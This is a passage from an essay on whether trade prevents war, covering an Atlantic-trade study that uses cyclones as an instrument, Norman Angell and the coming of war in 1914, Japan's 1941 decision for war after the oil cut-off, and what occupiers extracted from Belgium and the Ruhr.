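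A simple comparison of trade and war could mislead, because war disrupts trade and states also fought to capture it. The study therefore uses tropical cyclones as an instrument, meaning something that changes trade and affects war only through trade. Cyclones sank sailing ships, and the storm season was too long for sailors to avoid altogether. For each pair of countries, the study multiplies the year's departure from average cyclone activity by a measure of the sailing time to the Americas, predicted from wind patterns alone. A stormy year should reduce trade most for the countries with the longest voyages. If Atlantic trade prevents war, those countries should also become more likely to start fighting each other, relative to countries with short voyages.

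The data fit this pattern, even after controlling for rainfall in Europe, which might affect war through harvests, and after excluding naval wars, which storms could influence directly. The cyclone record is a weaker point because it comes from a statistical reconstruction smoothed over decades, so the test relies heavily on slow changes in storminess that may coincide with other slow changes. However, the result remains when each country is allowed its own time trend.

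The size of the effect is much less certain. According to the abstract on the authors' page, the growth of Atlantic trade reduced the chance that a pair starts a conflict by 14.35%, from a baseline of 2.30% a year. This would lengthen the average interval between conflicts started by a pair from about 43 years to about 51. The 2022 revision gives a figure of 19.22%, which the authors calculated from the regression that leaves out weather, although their introduction attributes it to the regression that includes weather.

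The abstract of the published version, *Atlantic Trade and Conflict in Europe* (2025), omits both percentages and reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in trade lowers conflict onset by 0.157 standard deviations. If the baseline rate of outbreaks is still 2.30%, that is a drop of about 2.35 percentage points, slightly more than the baseline itself. A probability can't fall below zero, so the direction of the estimate deserves more trust than its size.

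The evidence for Montesquieu's own version is weaker. Trade between the two European states themselves had no detectable calming effect, though wheat prices are a poorer guide here because neighbours share weather. Countries with more Atlantic trade had higher wages and smaller armies, which suggests that soldiers became more expensive (condition 3). If the lost-trade mechanism was at work, the effect should have been stronger for pairs that included Britain, France, Portugal or Spain, the main colonial powers. It was, but the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. Britain and France, two of the greatest Atlantic traders, fought each other in 64 of the 126 years from 1689 to 1815, so at best trade kept them from fighting even more.

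In a 2020 column for VoxEU, the authors reported that Atlantic trade had displaced war to Africa and Asia, but their 2022 revision finds no significant shift. A moderate shift would be hard to detect with only a dozen countries. The conflict data also include only clashes with at least 32 battle deaths, so they omit most of the violence behind the trade itself. European states had seized land in the Americas from its inhabitants, and slave ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa, many of them to grow the sugar and tobacco that Europe bought.

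## Norman Angell, the first global economy and the war of 1914

In the fifty years after Cobden's treaty with France, steamships, railways and the telegraph tied Europe's economies together far more closely. Norman Angell, an English journalist, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1909) that conquest between such economies was no longer profitable. The book appeared during a naval arms race between Britain and Germany, and by 1913 it had publishers in more than ten countries.

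### Angell's case against conquest

Angell accepted that conquest had once been profitable. Roman armies brought home slaves, and the Normans divided English land among their chiefs. His argument that conquest had become unprofitable applied only to rival industrial nations in fully settled territory.

Angell began by pointing out that when Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, the inhabitants kept their farms, houses and factories. A critic in the *Daily Mail* valued the provinces at $330 million and thought they brought Germany $40 million a year in revenue. Angell replied that they paid the imperial treasury about $5.6 million, at the same rate per head as Prussia, and cost it more than that. He argued that the annexation had made no ordinary German richer, just as Londoners would gain nothing if London annexed the county of Hertford. He added that no modern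 government could draw wealth from a territory and hand it out at a profit to people elsewhere. The East India Company had done something close to that in Bengal, so his claim depends heavily on the word "modern".

A conqueror might try to seize private wealth directly. Angell imagined a German army emptying the vaults of the Bank of England. Other British banks kept their reserves there, so depositors would panic and every bank would stop paying. Merchants across the world, including Germans, held bills payable in London, and these would become worthless. Angell expected German trade to lose many times what the army had stolen. He also expected German financiers to make their government leave private property alone, in which case Germany would gain nothing by winning.

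Angell also argued that a navy could not capture a rival's trade. A country's competitors were also its customers, and they had to sell goods before they could buy any, so a victor that ruined them would ruin its own markets. He thought investors already understood that wealth did not need an army's protection, since 3% Belgian bonds sold at 96 and 3% German bonds at 82. He granted that Belgium might disappear as a state, but expected its wealth to survive practically unchanged.

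Angell argued "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", though the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* notes that he has been widely misread. He thought nations armed because they believed conquest paid, so war would remain a danger until they stopped believing it. In the meantime, he expected finance to help prevent war, and quoted a French writer who credited economic ties with preventing one over Morocco. When war came in 1914, his Neutrality League tried to keep Britain out of it, an effort that McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace* calls fruitless.

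The outbreak of war produced a financial panic of the kind Angell described. The London Stock Exchange closed, and the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 10%, because foreign debtors could not send what they owed. Governments then suspended debts and guaranteed bills, and the war continued for four years. This exposes a gap in Angell's argument about confiscation, because fear of a credit collapse protects property only while there is credit to lose. Once the war had broken the credit system, an invader risked much less by looting, and Germany took a great deal from occupied Belgium.

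### The indemnity of 1871

The obvious counterexample to Angell was the $1 billion that Germany made France pay after the war of 1870 to 1871. The statistician Robert Giffen calculated in 1872 that the war had cost France $3.5 billion and left Germany with a net gain of $870 million.

Angell argued that the indemnity did Germany more harm than good. It pushed up German prices, which handicapped exporters, while France's heavy payments abroad raised the price of foreign bills and so gave French exporters a bonus. The indemnity also fed a speculative boom in Germany that collapsed in 1873. Between 1872 and 1877, deposits in German state savings banks fell by about 20%, while French deposits rose by about as much. In 1879 Bismarck, the chancellor who had imposed the indemnity, said Germany was slowly bleeding to death. France also enlarged its army after the defeat, so Germany had to keep at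 least 100,000 extra soldiers for forty years. Angell put their cost at $1 billion or more, which he thought was enough by itself to wipe out the profit.

The last calculation doesn't work, because Germany received the indemnity within about two years but paid for the soldiers over forty. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in the first section, a cost of $25 million a year for forty years was worth about $436 million in 1871, half of Giffen's net gain. The economic evidence is also weak. The panic of 1873 also struck Vienna and New York, which had received no indemnity. Interest rates were higher in Berlin than in Paris, but a fast-growing country often pays more for capital because it has more uses for it. Angell is more convincing when he shows that Germany handled the money badly than when he claims it would have been better off without it.

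The indemnity came to more than a fifth of France's yearly output, and German troops stayed on French soil until France had paid. France raised most of the money by selling bonds, and investors offered more than ten times the sum it sought in its 1872 loan. Angell expected international credit to make tribute unprofitable, but in this case it made the tribute easier to collect.

Angell also overlooked what Germany had gained in Lorraine. He listed the Thomas-Gilchrist process, which made steel from high-phosphorus ore, among the causes of German growth that had nothing to do with the Franco-Prussian War. But annexed Lorraine supplied about three-quarters of the iron ore that Germany mined in 1913. German firms could have bought that ore from France in peacetime, as they did from the French mines nearby, but not in wartime.

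### What the powers stood to lose

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, collect figures for trade before the war. Exports and imports together came to 54% of national product in France, 52% in Britain and 38% in Germany, but only 16% in Austria-Hungary. Their figures for particular pairs in 1913 include the following:

| Pair | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
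|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Long-term investment connected the rival camps less than short-term credit did. By the usual estimates, Britain had about £3.8 billion invested abroad in 1914, with less than 6% of it in Europe. France had 45 billion francs invested abroad, about a quarter of it in Russia, its ally. Short-term credit from London financed much of Germany's trade.

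In *Collateral Damage* (2005), Glick and Taylor compared the same pairs of countries in war and peace. In the First World War, trade between enemies fell by 95%, and trade between belligerents and neutrals by 42%. They converted lost trade into lost income, and valued each death at the average wage and each wound at half of it. By this estimate, lost trade cost the world the equivalent of a permanent 2.55% of its annual income, and deaths and injuries cost it 2.43%. Neutral countries lost 2.09% of their income through trade alone. The published version of *Collateral Damage* (2010) redid the calculation and again found that lost trade cost at least as much as the direct losses.

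The comparison leaves out ruined buildings and most military spending. It also uses an estimate, based on data from after 1945, that a country's income falls by about 2% when its trade falls by one percentage point of output. Economists dispute that figure because countries well placed for trade may be rich for other reasons. Even so, Angell seems to have been right that war between trading nations would be ruinous for commerce, including that of neutral countries. But the lost trade reduced belligerents' income by about 2.7%, which a government might accept if it thought its survival was at stake.

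### Why the war came anyway

Perhaps leaders ignored or misjudged these losses, though businessmen tried to warn them. The governor of the Bank of England begged the chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, to keep Britain out of the war, and the historian Joachim Remak counted businessmen among the strongest advocates of peace in every country. Some leaders in Berlin did take trade seriously, but it led them to the dangerous hope that Britain would stay neutral, partly to protect its commerce.

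Gartzke and Lupu reject the usual view that 1914 was a failure of interdependence. They argue that studying only the crisis that ended in war misses the crises that trade may have helped to settle. Britain and France came close to war over Siam in 1893 and at Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, and France and Germany clashed over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, but all four crises ended peacefully. In the second Moroccan crisis, French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, German shares fell, and financiers demanded that the government ease the tension. In the Balkans, where countries traded little with each other, crises led to war in 1876, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913. Austria-Hungary also had less to lose in a war with Serbia after it stopped importing Serbian livestock in 1906 and Serbia found other customers.

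Alliances spread a Balkan war to the rest of Europe. Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909, and Germany had declined to support Austria-Hungary in the Balkan Wars, so each had more reason to stand by its ally the next time. Because war would do both so much harm, each could also hope that a firm commitment would make the other give way. This is a version of the problem that Monteiro and Debs raise, in which a rival's dependence makes a government bolder.

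The pattern is real, but trade may not explain it. Morocco and Siam were distant prizes, while Austria-Hungary thought Serbian nationalism threatened its existence, and countries are more likely to fight over a threat like that however much they trade. Germany had other reasons to retreat over Morocco, including a navy too weak to face the French and British together. Gartzke and Lupu concede that they can't show from the records that fear of losing trade decided these crises. Germany and Russia, whose decisions spread the war, also had the largest trade of any pair in their table, which is awkward for their argument. Glick and Taylor found that trade helped to predict which countries would fight each other but not when, so it is unlikely to explain why peace survived in 1912 and failed in 1914.

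The political scientists Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney study trade policy instead of trade, and find that between 1865 and 1914 states with lower tariffs took part in fewer military disputes. Trade grew in these decades largely because transport became cheaper, while many governments were raising barriers. McDonald (2009) points out in *The Achilles' Heel of Liberal International Relations Theory?* that trade expanded despite extensive state control over private business. Tariffs sustained industries that had little stake in open markets, and gave governments revenue they could raise without bargaining for new taxes. Prussian landowners, who depended on subsidies to sell grain in western Russia, favoured a hostile policy towards Russia in the months before the war.

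On this account, condition 6 failed, but the volume of trade made the failure hard to see. Gartzke and Lupu object that protectionism was closely tied to the forces pushing states towards war, so it may have been a symptom of those forces. Britain also went to war despite keeping free trade.

Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory emphasizes condition 4. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, notes that whether states think interdependence will leave them vulnerable also matters in the theory. On this account, German leaders in 1914 feared that Britain, France and Russia would eventually shut German industry out of their territories. German exports had roughly doubled in the previous ten years, so this fear could not have come from current sales.

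There is better evidence that German leaders feared Russia's army. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. His reasoning closely resembles that of Fearon's declining state. Gartzke and Lupu doubt this explanation because Germany was a rising power, but Germany could gain on Britain and still fall behind Russia. In *1914, the Urkatastrophe of the 20th century*, Tooze also names Russia's coming development and the cost of the arms race as economic forces that any plausible account must include.

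### Capitalism and empire

Other writers thought capitalism, at least in some forms, encouraged conquest. J. A. Hobson, an English economist, argued in *Imperialism* (1902) that workers earned too little to buy what industry could produce, so the rich had more savings than they could invest profitably at home. They invested the money abroad and wanted the state to protect it. Hobson cited estimates that Britain earned £18 million from all its foreign and colonial trade in 1899, and £90 million to £100 million from investments abroad. Investors kept these gains while taxpayers paid for the empire. His remedy was higher wages and a fairer distribution of income, so that industry could sell its goods at home. Hobson and Angell could therefore agree that empire made the nation as a whole worse off, but Hobson thought it continued because influential people profited from it.

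Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, suggested in an article published weeks after the war began that the great powers might form a cartel, as large firms had done. They would give up their arms race and exploit the rest of the world together. This would bring peace only among the great powers and leave the colonies no safer.

Lenin replied in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916, that any such agreement would be only a truce. The powers would divide markets and colonies according to their strength, but capitalist economies grow at different speeds. A country that had outgrown its share would demand more, and only force could settle the matter. Lenin was describing, in Marxist terms, a commitment problem caused by shifting power. His argument is stronger than the claim that bankers wanted war, which has little support. As Niall Ferguson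 observes in a passage that Gartzke and Lupu quote, the wars that imperialism should have caused, between Britain and Russia or Britain and France in the 1870s to 1890s, never happened.

In 1919 the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that conquest was a holdover from an older society. Kings and warrior nobles had needed war to justify their position, and their habits and institutions outlasted the conditions that had produced them. He expected capitalism to weaken the desire for conquest because it gave people another outlet for their energy. He blamed the expansionism of capitalist countries on tariffs and cartels, which he thought had allied some industrialists with the old ruling class.

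This description fits the officers and landowners around the German and Austrian emperors well, but it fits the French republic and the British cabinet less well. His theory is also hard to test, because he could attribute any businessman's support for conquest to the influence of the old order.

### The six conditions in 1914

The war refutes the belief that a large volume of trade guarantees peace, but a single war can't show whether trade makes war less likely. Its origins are also little evidence about conditions 1 and 2, since no government started it to seize factories. Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, a poor farming country. Seizing resources became an aim later, when a German list of war aims from September 1914 included the French ore field at Briey, which suggests that ore was still worth conquering, even in industrial Europe.

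Condition 3 held but did not prevent the war. Some leaders hoped for a short campaign, but Moltke warned in late July that a general war would ruin the civilisation of most of Europe for decades. He still wanted to fight because he expected Germany to be weaker later.

The other three conditions were weak where it mattered most. Trade between Austria-Hungary and Serbia had already shrunk, and German leaders doubted their future access to markets (condition 4). Russia could not credibly promise not to use its new strength, and Germany invaded Belgium even though Prussia had guaranteed Belgian neutrality in an 1839 treaty (condition 5). Exporters and bankers had a great deal to lose, but in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg, emperors, ministers and generals decided whether to go to war (condition 6).

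## Japan's decision for war in 1941 and expectations of future trade

The evidence that fear of losing trade led to war is much stronger for Japan in 1941 than for Germany in 1914, because Japanese leaders discussed how long their oil would last at the same meetings where they chose war. The case is central to Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). His trade expectations theory is that heavy dependence on trade makes a state more peaceful when its leaders expect the trade to continue, and more likely to fight when they expect a rival to cut it off. Current trade can be a poor guide to these expectations. Copeland argues that the United States and the Soviet Union had reason to cooperate from 1972 to 1974 because they expected trade to grow from a very low level.

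McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) debate Copeland's book with him in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. Copeland illustrates dependence with a country that produces 100 without trade and 110 with it. Its industries come to rely on foreign supplies, so its output would fall to 85 if the trade stopped. Liberals count the 10 that trade added, and realists count the further 15 that the country would lose because it had specialised. Copeland counts both, for a total of 25.

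One critic, Patrick Shea, points out that the country could rebuild its industries and return to 100. Copeland replies that by then its rivals might have reached 115 or 130. He assumes that leaders care more about their country's security, and therefore its relative power, than about consumption.

The test in the first section can include these adjustment costs. There, trade was worth 10 a year, conquest was worth 400 and war cost 100. Suppose that losing the trade also costs 15 a year, unless the country wins the war and takes the supplies it needs. Attack then pays if the chance of winning is above the following level:

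| Adjustment costs | Trade is secure | Trade has an 80% chance of surviving each year | Trade has already stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 35% | 25% |
| 15 a year for five years | 79% | 33% | 21% |
| 15 a year for ever | 86% | 29% | 14% |

Most of the change comes from expectations (condition 4). Dependence strengthens the effect in both directions. A dependent country has more to lose from a failed attack while trade is secure, but once trade has stopped, it may prefer a war it will probably lose.

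### From the Depression to the war in China

World trade fell by about two-thirds in dollar value between 1929 and 1933. The price of raw silk, Japan's main export, roughly halved in the first two years. The United States raised many tariffs in 1930 but still admitted raw silk duty-free. Britain and its dominions agreed in 1932 to favour each other's goods, and in 1933 British India imposed a 75% duty on cotton cloth from outside the empire.

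These colonial barriers came too late to explain Japan's seizure of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, which began in September 1931. Officers of the Japanese garrison there staged a railway explosion and used it as a pretext to attack, without the cabinet's approval. Japan's exports also recovered quickly after it let the yen fall at the end of 1931, so the barriers did not stop it from selling abroad.

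Raw materials were a more lasting worry. Bonfatti and O'Rourke, in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, report that Japan's industrial output grew by 6.7% a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 1.2% in the United States. On the eve of war, Japan produced only 20.2% of the crude oil and 16.7% of the iron ore it used, and it imported all its nickel and bauxite. A group of army officers had concluded that future wars would be long and that a country relying on others for such materials would lose, so they wanted an empire that could supply itself.

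Their efforts to build one made Japan more dependent on imports. Fighting with China grew into a full-scale war in July 1937, and Japan's army expanded from 20 divisions in 1936 to 50 in 1941. The United States supplied two-thirds of Japan's oil in 1936 and roughly three-quarters of its imported scrap iron in the late 1930s. Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"* puts the American share of Japan's oil imports at about 80% by 1941.

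### The oil cut-off

In May 1939 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned President Roosevelt that if the United States cut off Japan's oil, Japan would probably send its fleet to seize the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. According to CIMSEC, a naval affairs organisation, the administration therefore kept allowing oil exports to Japan while it restricted other goods.

The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940, and in July Congress gave the president power to control exports. The government stopped sales of aviation fuel that summer and of scrap iron in the autumn, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, then a French colony. Japan could still buy crude oil. In a document from this period, the U.S. State Department counted licences for about 22 million barrels, or roughly 3 million tons, more than Japan had bought from the United States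 in any year of its war with China. Japan had yet to ship about three-quarters of this oil.

Japan also tried to secure oil from the Dutch East Indies, but the talks collapsed in June 1941. At an Imperial Conference on 2 July, held in the emperor's presence, Japan's leaders decided to extend their control in Indochina and Thailand even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Roosevelt offered to guarantee Japan access to Indochina's food and raw materials if the colony became neutral, but Japanese troops moved into the south anyway.

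Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch took similar measures. JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, says a ban on oil exports to Japan was announced on 1 August. The measures took Japan's government and high command completely by surprise, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, one of a series of histories that former Japanese officers prepared after the war.

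### Fifteen months of oil

Outsiders could only estimate how much oil Japan had stored. In June, the US naval attaché in Tokyo reported estimates of between 6 million and 10.8 million tons, according to Warships Research's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024). One of his sources thought Japan used about 5 million tons of crude a year. At the end of October, Japan's Planning Board put the stock at 8.4 million tons and made a forecast for a war starting in December. Oil use in the table below is calculated from the board's other figures.

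| Year of war | New supply (million tons) | Oil use (million tons) | Left at end of year (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

In the first year Japan would use about 560,000 tons of oil a month, so the existing stock alone would last fifteen months. Even if its forces captured the southern oil fields within four or five months, which the board thought necessary, reserves would fall to about eleven days' use by the end of the second year. If Japan waited until March to attack, the board expected demand to exceed supply by the middle of the second year.

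Suzuki had given a gloomier forecast at the Imperial Conference of 6 September. In *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, he predicted that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians. He expected war to halve Japan's industrial production at first. But if Japan took the key points in the south within three or four months, he thought it could start to obtain oil, rubber and tin after about six months and make full use of them after two years.

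Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, also warned in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* that the United States would be difficult to oppose by the second half of 1942. He admitted that Japan could neither conquer the enemy nor break its will to fight. His best hope was for Japan to seize the resource areas quickly and then hold out. The conference resolved to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October.

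The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted to continue negotiating after that. In *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton describes how the talks came to depend on whether Japan would accept the American demand to withdraw its troops from China. On 14 October Konoe urged Hideki Tojo, the war minister, to give way for a time. Tojo refused, Konoe resigned, and Tojo became prime minister.

On 5 November the new government approved two last offers. Under the second, Japan would leave southern Indochina, while the United States would sell it oil, help it obtain materials from the Dutch East Indies and stop hindering a settlement with China on Japanese terms. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, thought accepting it would amount to surrender. On 26 November he proposed that Japan withdraw from both China and Indochina. Japan's leaders chose war on 1 December and within a week attacked the American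 fleet at Pearl Harbor so that it could not interfere with the conquest of the south.

Japan's leaders reasoned much like Fearon's declining state, which fights because it expects to be weaker next year. The oil cut-off sped up Japan's decline and made its timing more predictable.

### Did fear of losing trade cause the war?

The strongest objection to Copeland is that Japan brought the embargo on itself. Jeffrey Record, an American defence analyst, identifies Japanese aggression in East Asia as the root cause of the war. The United States was offering to restore trade if Japan changed course in China, so Japan's leaders did not face a simple choice between fighting and economic decline. They could have had good trade prospects by giving up a conquest that was already draining their economy. They may have doubted that the Americans would keep the bargain, but Tojo objected to the concessions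 it required.

Copeland replies that Roosevelt had another reason for withholding oil. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Japan might have used American oil to attack the Soviets from the east. In his view, Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place knowing that they would draw Japan south. This is controversial, since American military leaders were asking for more time and, until late November, Roosevelt was considering a temporary agreement. The interpretation also narrows what the theory explains, because in McAllister and colleagues, Copeland accepts Shea's point that Japan would have attacked either north or south. Expectations of trade would then explain why Japan fought the United States and not the Soviet Union, but not why it was determined to go to war at all.

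Military politics is part of that explanation. Copeland thinks domestic pressures rarely decide between war and peace. Benjamin Fordham responds that such pressures also determine who makes the decision, and that in Japan they included assassination. Naval officers killed Prime Minister Inukai in 1932, and in 1936 army rebels killed Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, who had tried to restrain military spending. The men who remained by 1941 thought Japan's status as a great power was worth a war that many of them expected to lose. Condition 6 had therefore failed years before the oil cut-off.

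*Japan*, a documentary history, finds that conspiracy explains much about Manchuria in 1931 but played practically no part in the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. Ministers and commanders debated that decision for months, so a few fanatics were not solely to blame. Nagano had at first advised the emperor to abandon the alliance with Germany and reach agreement with the Americans. By October he was arguing against further hopeless negotiations, because the navy was losing its chance to strike first.

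The political scientist Scott Sagan described the war as a mutual failure of deterrence. Japan hoped its alliance with Germany and Italy would deter the United States from interfering, and the United States hoped economic pressure would stop Japan's advance. Record agrees, arguing that Americans overestimated the power of sanctions and underestimated the role of fear and honour in Japanese decisions, while the Japanese underestimated American resolve. Sanctions can deter an attack only if the target expects to keep or recover its trade by holding back. By November Japan's leaders had little hope of that on terms they would accept, so the pressure encouraged them to attack sooner.

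Roosevelt may not have intended to stop the oil completely. Friar Musings' *The Financial Freeze* (2026) explains that Japan needed two approvals, an export licence for the goods and a release of frozen funds to pay for them. Officials could therefore refuse to release the funds and block a sale that the president had left legal. Miller (2023) argues in *Bankrupting the Enemy* that this happened. He thinks Roosevelt meant the freeze to be temporary and holds Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, responsible for denying Japan the money. Lehmann (2009) disagrees and treats the embargo as the deliberate result of a policy that went back to the years after the First World War.

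This dispute matters more for judging American policy than for testing Copeland's theory, because Japanese leaders saw only that the oil had stopped, and Roosevelt left the cut-off in place throughout the autumn. But if Miller is right, a few officials turned a warning into something much closer to an ultimatum, which would mean that condition 4 can fail without any head of government deciding to end trade.

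Shea argues that if expectations of future trade drive war, Japan should have attacked before the Americans cut off its oil. Copeland answers that states try diplomacy first, and that Japan made three attempts in 1941 to have the sanctions relaxed. The decision of 2 July is better evidence for him, because Japan accepted the risk of war after failing to secure Dutch oil but while it could still buy American oil. But the army had made expansion into south-east Asia official policy in 1936, so fear for the oil supply cannot be the whole reason for the advance.

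Copeland applies his argument well beyond Japan, to 40 periods of great-power politics between 1790 and 1991. He judges that his theory explains at least part of what happened in 65% of them, and he credits the liberal argument about lost trade with only 7%. Fordham objects that Copeland chose periods of crisis and war, along with the years leading up to them. This leaves out cases such as Britain and the United States after 1896, where growing trade may have helped to prevent a crisis. The comparison is therefore biased against the liberal argument, and the 7% figure is a poor measure of how often trade preserves peace.

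### Why a growing importer might attack

Another objection, from Monteiro and Debs, is that Copeland does not trace expectations of trade to objective features of the international system. Without such a link, it is easy to find pessimism in the records once a war has happened. Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model gives the pessimism a definite source.

The model has an industrial leader, a follower that is catching up, and a third country rich in raw materials. Every year the leader and follower build armies and then divide something they both want, either by agreement or by war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined forces. Because they bargain again each year, they face the commitment problem that Fearon describes. If trade continues during war, only the leader ever has a reason to attack.

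A blockade can reverse the result, because both armies and consumer goods require raw materials. In a simplified example, the leader's economy grows from 100 to 110 and the follower's from 50 to 80. If military strength matches the size of the economy, the follower's chance of winning rises from 33% to 42%. But if the follower has only enough raw materials of its own to run an economy of 40, and the leader's navy can stop its imports, its chance falls from 29% to 27%, even though its economy has grown much faster.

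The follower would also lose 10 from the blockade at first but 40 later. This gives it a second reason to fight early, which can be enough even if its relative strength is not falling. The follower may also seize the resource-rich country even when it knows the leader will respond with war.

Bonfatti and O'Rourke think Japan in 1941 fits their model best, although they do not claim it explains the whole war. Such wars are too rare for a statistical test. The fit is imperfect because in the model the leader blockades the follower only after war begins, whereas the United States cut off Japan's oil in peacetime. Conquering the resource-rich country is also free in the model, while Japan's war in China was expensive and increased its need for imports. Taking the oil fields did not remove the danger of blockade, because the oil still had to reach Japan by sea. The Planning Board expected to lose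 at most a million tons of shipping a year, but by the end of the second year losses exceeded what Japan could build.

In some versions of the model, the leader can preserve peace by giving up its ability to blockade. The leader will refuse if the follower is catching up very fast, because it would then itself want to attack the follower. The leader would give up less by promising not to use its navy, but the follower would have to believe the promise. After 1945 Japan imported far more oil along sea routes that the US Navy controlled, and did not try to conquer a supply of its own. Vulnerability to blockade therefore seems to lead to war only when a country also expects a serious conflict with whoever controls the sea.

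Germany's leaders in the 1930s also wanted to escape blockade, having seen hunger at home during the First World War. In 1934 and 1936 they adopted plans for greater autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, but Germany still imported most of its oil and much of its metal ore. Hitler wanted *Lebensraum*, or living space, to be gained by conquering farmland and raw materials in eastern Europe for German use and settlement. In 1939 he told a Swiss diplomat that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany again. His pact with the Soviet Union that August gave him access to many of these goods through trade, and in 1940 the Soviets supplied 34% of Germany's imported oil and 74% of its phosphates. Germany invaded in June 1941 while deliveries were still arriving. Hitler may have doubted that Stalin would supply him indefinitely, but fear of a cut-off does not explain the war's racial aims.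 German planners intended to take food from Soviet territory and let tens of millions of its inhabitants starve. Because they wanted the land without most of its people, they had little reason to value trade with them.

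## What occupiers took from industrial economies, 1914 to 1989

Most of what Germany got from its conquests in the Second World War came from France, the Netherlands and other industrial countries, not from the Soviet farmland it had wanted. This is a problem for commercial peace theory, which predicts that force cannot extract much of a country's wealth (condition 2) if that wealth lies in people's work and organisation (condition 1).

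Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argued that modern societies are easier to exploit than poor ones, provided the conqueror is ruthless. Many scholars had expected the conqueror of an industrial country to find little to take and to have a large garrison to pay for, because a nationalist population could organise strikes and sabotage. Liberman's evidence came from Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr in 1923 and 1924, western Europe under the Nazis, Japan's empire, and Soviet rule in eastern Europe.

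### Why a modern country might be easier to control

An occupier can take more from a richer country. If each person needs 40 units of output a year to stay fit for work, a country that produces 50 units per person can give up 10 per person, while one that produces 100 can give up 60.

More surprisingly, Liberman claims that industrial societies are easier for an occupier to control than agrarian ones. A farming family in the hills can feed itself and hide, but a factory worker depends on wages, a ration card and a train, and the factory depends on coal, credit and orders. An occupier can cut off any of these from a few offices in the capital, and it also takes over a working tax system, police force and lists of where people live. If every worker refused to cooperate at once, the occupier would get nothing, but anyone who refuses alone loses pay and food and risks arrest, and censorship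 makes it hard to find out who else would join. Similarly, a firm that turns down the occupier's orders may lose its coal and then its workers.

Liberman measures the result by cumulativity, which compares the conqueror's net gain with what the conquered country would have contributed at the conqueror's own rate of war spending. Suppose the conqueror spends half its output on war. At that rate, a country that produced 100 before conquest would contribute 50. If its output drops to 80, and the conqueror takes 30 and spends 5 on garrisons and police, the net gain is 25, so cumulativity is 50%. Overall, Liberman estimates that a conquered industrial country is worth about half as much as a committed ally. The reviewer Alex Danchev called this figure surprisingly high in *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996).

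### Belgium and the Ruhr

Liberman found that conquest did not pay significantly in Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation. Brooks (1999) notes in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that Liberman blamed both failures on a lack of ruthlessness.

Germany charged occupied Belgium 40 million francs a month from late 1914 and later raised this to 60 million. The total came to about 2.3 billion francs, little more than 1% of what Germany spent on the war. Getting Belgians to work was harder. The British blockade cut their factories off from imported materials, and many workers preferred unemployment to working for Germany. They could refuse because an American-led relief commission was feeding the country, and Germany had agreed not to take that food. In October 1916 Germany began deporting the unemployed, and it took about 60,000 people to Germany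 before the Kaiser stopped in response to protests at home and abroad. Germany also dismantled many Belgian factories for machinery and scrap, which left less to exploit later. In Luxembourg, which already belonged to the German customs union, the steelworks kept supplying Germany, and German troops broke a strike there in 1917.

France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel production, in January 1923 after Germany defaulted on reparations. Miners, officials and employers refused to cooperate. 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016) describes how the occupiers drove out German officials, took over the taxation of mines and sealed the border with the rest of Germany. The blockade disrupted food supplies, and 300,000 starving children went to farms in unoccupied Germany. Supporting idle mines and factories ruined Germany's currency, and the new chancellor, Gustav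 Stresemann, called off the resistance in September. Mine owners then agreed to resume coal deliveries.

Passive resistance therefore lasted about eight months, and only because a government outside the occupied zone paid for it. It is less clear whether the occupation made money. 1914-1918-online finds that France gained little material benefit, while the historian Sally Marks judged the occupation profitable. France could not keep the Ruhr in any case, because its finances were deteriorating and the plan it accepted in return for American and British help required its troops to leave.

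The neighbouring Rhineland, which the Allies had held since the armistice, gives an idea of what it cost to hold territory. In December 1925 Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, told Parliament that the armies there had cost about 4.7 billion gold marks, of which Germany had covered about 3.4 billion (Hansard, 1925). France had recovered 90% of its costs, and the United States only 19%.

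### Western Europe under German occupation

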